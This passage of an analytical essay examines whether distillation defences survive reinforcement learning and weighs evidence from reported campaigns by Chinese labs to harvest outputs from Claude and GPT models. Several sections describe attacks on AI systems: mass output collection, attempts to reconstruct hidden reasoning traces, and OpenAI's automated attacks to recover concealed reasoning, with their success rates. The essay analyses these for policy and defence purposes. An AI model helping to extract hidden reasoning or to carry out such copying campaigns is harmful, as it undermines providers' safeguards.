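| | mild setting | 14.0 | 21.4 |

The Qwen results support the claim in the title of *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*. At the mild setting, the defence lowered the student's score by 7.3 points after imitation but did not lower it after RL. Only the high setting still lowered the student's score after RL, and at that setting the teacher lost 86% of its accuracy, which made it useless.

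But there was almost nothing to protect in the Qwen experiment. The student scored 40.3% after RL without any teacher, and 40.6% when it first imitated the unaltered text. If the teacher's text adds only 0.3 points, a student trained on a spoiled version can't end up much worse off. The individual benchmarks support the title somewhat better than the average does. On Minerva, imitating unaltered text added 2.5 points after RL, and the students trained on low and mild text kept nearly all of that gain. On MATH-500, it added 1.4 points and they kept almost none, though differences this small could easily be chance on a test of 500 problems.

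Llama had more to gain from a teacher, and the defence still worked on it after RL. At the low setting, students trained on altered text scored 1.4 points below those trained on unaltered text before RL, and 5.6 points below them after it. Testing the students only after imitation would therefore have underestimated the defence.

Llama even seems to have done worse with the altered text than with no teacher, but that comparison is shaky. The scores for RL without a teacher match those of the paper's main experiment on every benchmark, and that experiment used easier training questions than the other Llama runs in the table.

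Javaheri and colleagues suggest that the Llama students may have done worse simply because their teacher was worse. That may well be true, but it wouldn't matter to a provider that cares only about the student. The stronger objection is that the defence started to work only at a strength that cut the teacher's accuracy by a tenth, which paying customers would notice. Two weaker settings, which should reduce the teacher's accuracy less, had no visible effect on the Llama student after imitation.

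These results don't settle whether the effect of antidistillation sampling lasts through RL, because there is only one small student on each side. They are also limited to mathematics and to students of at most 3 billion parameters, and they don't cover trace rewriting.

### Why RL can close a gap or widen it

The formula for ideal RL with a KL penalty allows both outcomes. In this formula, a defence changes only the student's starting probability of success, p_ref. RL then multiplies the odds of success, p/(1 − p), by e^{1/β}, whatever they were at the start. When β is 0.2, that factor is about 148.

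| Question | Text it imitated | Success before RL | Success after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | unaltered | 40% | 99.0% |
| Easier | altered | 20% | 97.4% |
| Harder | unaltered | 2% | 75.2% |
| Harder | altered | 0.2% | 22.9% |

On the easier question, the gap shrinks from 20 points to less than 2, because both students end up close to 100%. On the harder question, it grows from less than 2 points to 52. In real training, the student trained on altered text would probably do even worse on the harder question, because only about 3% of its groups of 16 rollouts would contain a correct answer, compared with 28% for the other student.

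A benchmark contains questions of both kinds, and the overall gap depends on the mixture. The Llama student started with a much lower score than the Qwen student, so more of the questions were probably of the harder kind for it. That would explain why RL widened one gap and closed the other, but confirming it would require success rates for individual questions.

### Testing at the reasoning boundary

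If a defence makes the student less reliable, RL is good at repairing the damage. To do lasting harm, the defence has to make some problems so hard for the student that RL rarely finds a successful attempt to reinforce. Single-attempt accuracy measures this poorly, and pass@k at large *k* measures it better.

Suppose a test has 100 problems. A student trained on unaltered text solves each of 80 problems with probability 0.4 per attempt and each of the other 20 with probability 0.05. A *broad* defence halves the student's success rate on every problem. A *narrow* defence leaves the success rate on the 80 easier problems unchanged but lowers it to 0.001 on each of the 20 harder ones.

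| Text it imitated | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 33% | 99% |
| Broad defence | 16.5% | 96% |
| Narrow defence | 32% | 81% |

After RL, the broad defence may have achieved very little, even though it looks like a great success by the usual test. The narrow defence may have left the student unable to solve nearly a fifth of the problems after RL, though it looks useless by that test.

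*Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary* recommends this kind of test because the student's reasoning boundary after imitation indicates how far later RL could take it. The paper is probably an earlier version of part of Javaheri and colleagues' work, since both make the same argument and the later paper's acknowledgements mention a workshop version. The two therefore shouldn't count as independent support for each other.

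Kang and colleagues, who weren't studying defences, provide better support. In their experiments, pass@64 after imitation predicted the score after RL much better than the single-attempt score did. However, their students all imitated ordinary text. The antidistillation results above are single-attempt scores, so they don't show whether pass@k would have predicted that the defence would hold for Llama and fail for Qwen.

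Pass@k can also overstate the risk that a defence will fail. RL usually stops far short of the student's boundary, as Yue and colleagues' long run showed, so a high pass@64 after imitation shows only that the defence could fail. The direct test is to run RL on three students and compare them: one trained on unaltered text, one on altered text, and one with no teacher. The third is needed to distinguish a defence that failed from a teacher whose text wouldn't have helped that student even unaltered. Since RL takes a lot of compute, it makes sense to measure pass@k first and run RL only for defences that keep it low.

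### What protection still buys

A defence that RL eventually overcomes still makes the student's developer pay for more RL. Suppose a student trained on unaltered text would start with a 10% success rate, and one trained on altered text would start at 1%. With groups of 16 rollouts, the second student would need about 5.5 times as many rollouts for each useful group. This penalty shrinks as the student improves, but even if it had applied to the whole of DeepScaleR's $4,500 run, the bill would have been about $25,000. That would strain a university group's budget but not a company's. A large laboratory that is short of chips would lose more, because its rollouts cost far more and it can't easily buy extra capacity.

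Delays may also accumulate. CNAS argues that developers can use what a model gains in post-training to pre-train its successor. If so, a setback in one round would carry over to the next. The small gap in Javaheri and colleagues' second round of training is consistent with this, but it is weak evidence for such a large claim.

Hiding a model's reasoning delays imitation only if the reasoning stays hidden. OpenAI ran automated attacks that tried to recover it. Attacks on reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, as Okdiario reports. These are OpenAI's own figures and cover only attacks it thought of, but they suggest that the reasoning was not very well protected until late 2026.

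Anthropic said early evidence suggested that new safeguards had cut the data harvested from its models by around 90% to 99%, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. Students may not learn proportionally less, however. By Lambert's estimate of the exchanges that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026, one percent would still be 1.5 to 4 billion tokens. The upper end is nearly as much text as DeepSeek used to train its six distilled models. RL also closed most of the gap between students that Liu and colleagues trained on larger and smaller sets of teacher data.

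The developers may also have switched to another company's models. IBTimes UK reports claims from anonymous sources that Anthropic's restrictions pushed Chinese laboratories towards OpenAI's models, which the laboratories considered less well defended. Nobody has published technical evidence for this. If this is true, the safeguards protected Anthropic but did much less to stop distillation overall.

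Hiding or degrading the reasoning should protect longest on tasks whose results are hard to check, because RL can repair a badly taught student only if there is a way to tell its successes from its failures. A student that learned to write legal analysis or plan biology experiments from altered text has no answer key to correct itself against. A judge model could provide some of the missing feedback, with all the weaknesses that judge models have. Protection should be weaker in cybersecurity, the subject of OpenAI's study, since a developer can often check whether an exploit works by running it against a test system. These are inferences from how RL works, because none of the experiments here tested a defence on a task without a mechanical check.

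Hiding the reasoning also harms users. O'Shei objects that customers are billed for reasoning they can't read, and that this reasoning often gives the first sign that an autonomous agent is going wrong. Summaries let users see some of it. Javaheri and colleagues add that summaries also keep memorized passwords and access keys out of the text users see, a benefit unrelated to distillation. But the researchers doubt that any defence applied to single responses can stop distillation in general. A mathematician who asks for a proof needs the same steps as a developer who wants to train on it, so leaving steps out harms both. They would prefer that providers look for patterns across many related requests, although this is difficult when the requests come from many accounts.

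Refusing to answer is a blunter defence that leaves a rival with no response to train on. Claude Fable 5 declines cybersecurity questions, and Javaheri and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that this foiled a rival's attempt to use the model to improve its own cyber skills. The rival could still train on such tasks with RL alone, but it would have to start from what its model could already do. Refusals also deny answers to legitimate security researchers. Javaheri and colleagues consider that a sensible trade-off in cybersecurity, but a provider could hardly refuse to answer questions about mathematics or ordinary programming.

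## How much real models owe to copying and how much to their own training

Hiding or degrading a model's reasoning is worthwhile only if rivals gain a lot by copying it. American companies and officials say that Chinese developers benefit this much. They have published plenty of evidence of large-scale copying, but very little about how much it improved the developers' models.

### The reported campaigns

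OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in January 2025, a few weeks after DeepSeek's cheaply trained model made headlines, according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation*. Just Security reports that in February 2026, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees were systematically collecting outputs from OpenAI's models.

The same month, Anthropic attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese companies. The shares in the table are rough because Anthropic gave only lower bounds.

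| Company | Exchanges | Share | What Anthropic says the company wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | about 1% | reasoning, grading against rubrics, censorship-safe answers to political questions |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | about 20% | tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | almost 80% | coding by agents, tool use and the coordination of tools |

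Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces as well. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its requests to it within 24 hours. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

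The numbers in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) are much larger. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) lists over 151 million exchanges for Alibaba and 23 million for Moonshot from May through July, over 12.1 million for DeepSeek in 14 days, 3.4 million for Zhipu (Z.AI) in 17 days, and 400,000 for Xiaomi in 20 days. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, according to the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd. Lawfare reports that Anthropic had already told US lawmakers about 28.8 million exchanges with Alibaba between April 22 and June 5. The two Alibaba periods overlap, so adding their totals would count some exchanges twice.

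DeepSeek had about 80 times as many exchanges with Claude over two weeks in July as Anthropic had reported for it in February. Either DeepSeek had started using Claude far more, or Anthropic had become better at detecting it. The number of exchanges is also a poor guide to the number of training examples. A software task can take 50 rounds of interaction, so if Anthropic counts every round as an exchange, 151 million exchanges might come from about 3 million tasks.

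Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reported on September 30 that OpenAI had accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation. The campaign targeted hidden reasoning. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI* reports that it began on July 1, reached up to 16,000 requests on July 24 and 25, and ended by July 28. OpenAI isn't sure that everyone involved belonged to one group, but it links a core group to Moonshot.

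Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on July 16, so the busiest days came too late to help train that version. If each of the 16,000 requests had produced one training example, they would total only about 2% of the roughly 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to train its six distilled models. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in an interview that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained K3 on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*.

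### The agencies' advisory and China's reply

The US government took up the companies' complaints in April 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, sent federal agencies a memo about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by mostly China-based actors, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued their joint advisory, which names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI.

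The agencies say these six companies have taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since late 2024. According to Help Net Security's summary, DeepSeek used the data to help train R1 and V3, R1's base model. If so, R1-Zero may still have learned from American models' outputs during pre-training, even though it skipped the imitation stage. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately include such data in V3's training.

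CyberScoop quotes the agencies' conclusion that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy. The agencies infer this largely from the scale of the collection, which is decent evidence of what the companies hoped to gain but doesn't measure what they gained. The agencies are more careful about the state's role, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that the government could have been aware of the campaigns without directing them.

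China's commerce ministry rejected the advisory the next day. A spokesperson called the claims groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. The spokesperson also threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies. The Next Web reports that none of the six companies answered requests for comment.

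The ministry also accused the US of having "extensively distilled Chinese models", ITPro reports. There is at least one reported example. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) repeats a South China Morning Post report that Thinking Machines generated early training data for its Inkling model with other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so training on their outputs may well be allowed. The example shows that learning from a foreign rival's model isn't unique to China, but it doesn't rebut the charge of unauthorized copying.

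Chinese researchers have also described some of their copying in print. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for a story that The Straits Times ran as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In one 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on the resulting 10,750 examples. Alibaba researchers wrote in 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in other languages for smaller Qwen models. These papers show that the practice is common, but they describe side projects, not the training of the companies' best models.

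### Three uses of a teacher, and which of them count as copying

The simplest use of the collected outputs is imitation. Anthropic says that companies also had Claude generate the "tens of thousands of unique tasks" that RL requires, and that DeepSeek had it grade answers. The agencies report that Moonshot used American models to improve both imitation and RL, and that MiniMax collected data for RL.

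Generating tasks may be the most efficient use of a teacher model. DeepScaleR's entire RL run used 40,000 problems, so tens of thousands of good tasks could support a similarly substantial run. The student can practise on each task many times without querying the teacher again. Using the teacher to grade answers takes far more requests, unless the developer trains a local judge, and Lambert doubts that grading helps much.

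CNAS adds data cleaning, in which the teacher removes errors and duplicates from material that the developer already had.

These uses make "copying" hard to define. Suppose Claude writes a programming task with unit tests, and a student model learns to solve it through RL. The student never sees Claude's solution and learns only from its own attempts, but it needs a task from somebody else's model to practise on. Its gain counts as copying if the term covers any use of the teacher, but as the student's own training if the term covers only imitation.

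### The case that copying matters greatly

CNAS expects copying to help a developer more than once. A student that has imitated good solutions can solve harder problems during RL and so learn from them, and its developer can use the improved model to help pre-train the next one. The first part of this argument fits GRPO, in which a student learns nothing from a question it never solves.

CNAS's other main argument is based on how much effort the companies put into these campaigns. They are technically skilled and compete in a cutthroat market, so if the campaigns weren't helping, CNAS writes, "it would be a remarkable strategic error." MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within a day, which suggests that its engineers valued the data.

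But a company will pay for anything it expects to be worth more than it costs, and this data costs little. At $10 per million tokens, even Lambert's highest estimate for the February campaigns comes to only $4 million, while frontier training runs cost hundreds of millions. A developer might buy the data even if it expected only a slightly better model, so its willingness to pay shows that copying helps, but not that it helps a lot.

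CNAS also cites Chinese researchers. Zhang Chi, a former ByteDance engineer, appeared to confirm that distillation is widespread. Wang Xiang of Fudan University said that Chinese companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts", which is suggestive, though the quoted sentence doesn't mention distillation. CNAS's most direct evidence comes from Epoch AI, which found in limited measurements that distillation meaningfully improved a publicly available model on specific benchmarks.

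A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disputed this, saying distillation was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and Reuters reports no measurements from either side.

Anthropic says the Chinese companies' progress depends "in significant part" on American models. Besides wanting to protect its product, Anthropic supports export controls on chips, and rapid Chinese progress looks like evidence that the controls have failed unless copying explains it. These interests don't make Anthropic wrong, but they are a reason to treat its estimate of how much copying helped more cautiously than its count of exchanges.

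### The case that its share is shrinking

Lambert wrote in August 2026 that distillation was becoming less important to the final model. He was answering the commentator Ben Thompson, who had argued that distillation was becoming more important and was now happening during RL.

Lambert thinks copied responses mainly help to start a student's reasoning behavior. The developer still has to generate and filter more data, often from the student's own successful attempts, and then run extensive RL. Imitation used to supply most of what post-training added to a base model, but its share has fallen as developers have scaled up RL. He makes an exception for fields that are new to a developer. On CritPt, a physics benchmark where American models are far ahead, he thinks a first set of copied solutions would probably be very useful.

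He also argues that open-weight models are often good enough as teachers, and may be easier to learn from than Claude or GPT. The imitation experiments support this, since the strongest teacher often didn't produce the best student. If open-weight teachers are good enough, a Chinese company could lose access to every closed American model and still run its imitation stage.

CNAS interprets the availability of open teachers differently. Once one Chinese company has absorbed abilities from an American model, others can learn them from that company's open model. Suppose Alibaba trains a Qwen model partly on Claude's outputs, and a smaller company then trains its student on Qwen's. The smaller company has never used Claude, but some of its student's ability may still come from Claude. Open teachers therefore reduce the need for new copying from American companies, but their availability doesn't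 show how much of the students' ability comes from earlier copying.

Lambert bases his argument on experience of building open models, not on measurements of Kimi or GLM. He describes the samples DeepSeek reportedly collected for RL as very few, but he wrote this before Anthropic reported 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days. He also says that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 came too early to have learned much from Claude Fable 5. This is probably true, but the agencies say that by mid-2026 Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and its models could have learned a lot from those.

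Microsoft has adopted a version of Lambert's view. In its technical report on MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI (2026) lists as a design principle that "capabilities should be learned, not inherited". It concedes that imitation is faster, but says that the result lacks the steerability and robustness that a long RL run needs. Microsoft has the resources to take the slower route. A company short of chips has more reason to imitate, so Microsoft's choice is weak evidence of what Chinese companies would have achieved without a teacher.

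### Two ways to compute imitation's share

CNAS and Lambert also have different quantities in mind. Let s₀ be a base model's score, s_I its score after imitation, s_R its score after RL alone, and s_IR its score after both. One way to compute imitation's share of the total gain is to credit it with whatever the student gained before RL started:

$$\text{share by stage}=\frac{s_I-s_0}{s_{IR}-s_0}$$

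This is close to what Lambert describes when he compares the gain from imitation with the gain from everything after it. Another way is to ask how much of the gain would disappear if the developer skipped imitation and ran only RL:

$$\text{share by removal}=\frac{s_{IR}-s_R}{s_{IR}-s_0}$$

CNAS argues that imitation makes the later RL more productive, so its argument is about what a model would lose if the imitation were removed. The two shares can differ enormously, as they do for two small students in Javaheri and colleagues' comparison of imitation and RL on mathematics problems.

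| Student | Base | Imitation | RL | Both | Share by stage | Share by removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.2 | 19.8 | 24.3 | 30.5 | 62% | 22% |
| Gemma 2B | 10.6 | 13.5 | 14.7 | 21.5 | 27% | 62% |

Llama got most of its gain from imitation, but RL alone would have produced much of that gain. Imitation seemed to add little to Gemma at first, but without it Gemma would have lost more than half of its final gain. Both students are small, and a few points of noise could change Gemma's percentages a lot. Still, the results show that Lambert could be right that imitation supplies a shrinking part of the improvement, while CNAS is also right that removing it would badly damage the final model.

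### The missing experiment

CNAS would like someone to measure the contribution of copying by training a Chinese company's base model twice under identical conditions, once with the copied data and once without it, and comparing the results. Outsiders can't do this because they lack the base model, the company's own training data and the copied data, which is scattered among the American companies that served the requests. CNAS estimates that even with all three, the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and it cites an Epoch AI projection of more than $1 billion by 2027.

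The developers are much better placed to run such a test, but they have little reason to publish the result. A large effect would support the accusations against them, and they would have to disclose what they had collected to show that the effect was small.

One experiment might not answer the question for long, either. CNAS notes that a teacher's value as a grader probably differs a lot between problems that take 10,000 tokens and problems that take 10 million. Smaller experiments can provide reference points, and CNAS recommends more of them. Javaheri and colleagues' comparison is one such experiment, but its largest student had 8 billion parameters, and nobody knows whether the shares stay the same in models a hundred times that size.

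Analysts sometimes look for signs of copying in a model's benchmark scores. CNAS says that Chinese models come closer to American ones on technical benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified than on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI. Distillation could explain this pattern, since technical skills may be easier to extract from another model. But CNAS acknowledges that the pattern is equally consistent with companies choosing to spend limited resources on skills that customers pay for.

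Both strength in technical subjects and weakness in mathematics can look like evidence of copying. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, Kimi K3 scored close to leading American models on popular benchmarks but lagged in mathematics and, in an independent British test, fell far behind in cybersecurity. The Decoder suggests that both gaps could be signs of distillation. Z.AI's GLM-5.3 doesn't fit this pattern in cybersecurity. The agencies accuse Z.AI of distillation too, but Ruberry reports that Anthropic has warned that the model's hacking abilities rival those of Claude Mythos.

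Some Chinese models have introduced themselves as Claude. Lambert explains this as a side effect of imitation, because the student learns phrases that appear regularly in the teacher's text. These introductions are good evidence that the training data included Claude's text, but a student could pick up the name from a small amount of text that did little for its reasoning.

### Why technical defences leave the incentive in place

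If copying is cheap and probably useful, making it harder may not be enough to stop it. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures that raise the cost of copying or lower the quality of the resulting model are unlikely to change the incentives on their own, and concludes that broader policy tools might be needed.

The argument about cost is plausible at these prices. If defences made the text ten times as expensive, the February campaigns would have cost up to $40 million instead of $4 million. That is still much less than a frontier training run, and a developer could also collect less text and choose it more carefully. Anthropic's safeguards show that a provider can greatly reduce the supply. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic says distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens through its platform. But a smaller supply makes each remaining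 token more valuable, and developers can go to other providers.

Lowering the quality of responses also has limits. The agencies recommend that providers vary their responses, limit the depth of reasoning for suspected distillers, or send them to weaker models without telling them. RL may repair some of the damage to the student model, at least on tasks where answers can be checked reliably. The Next Web objects that ordinary customers wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers without knowing it.

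Sanctions would weaken the incentive more directly, because they could cost a company far more than the copied text is worth. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in July that sanctions and trade blacklisting would be "on the table" for covert distillation that amounts to intellectual-property theft, according to The Straits Times. A bill to punish and deter such distillation passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in April. Any such rule has to distinguish the companies' campaigns from ordinary research. Toner (2026) noted in Senate testimony that academics also distill models from major AI companies, and that most people consider this legitimate as long as the academics aren't building a commercial competitor. The government would also have to prove who was responsible, and OpenAI couldn't tie everyone in the July campaign to Moonshot.

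If CNAS is right, cutting off access to American teacher models would set Chinese developers back considerably, but they would also have the strongest reasons to pay more or take greater risks to keep copying. If Lambert is right, many would switch to open-weight teachers and carry on with RL.
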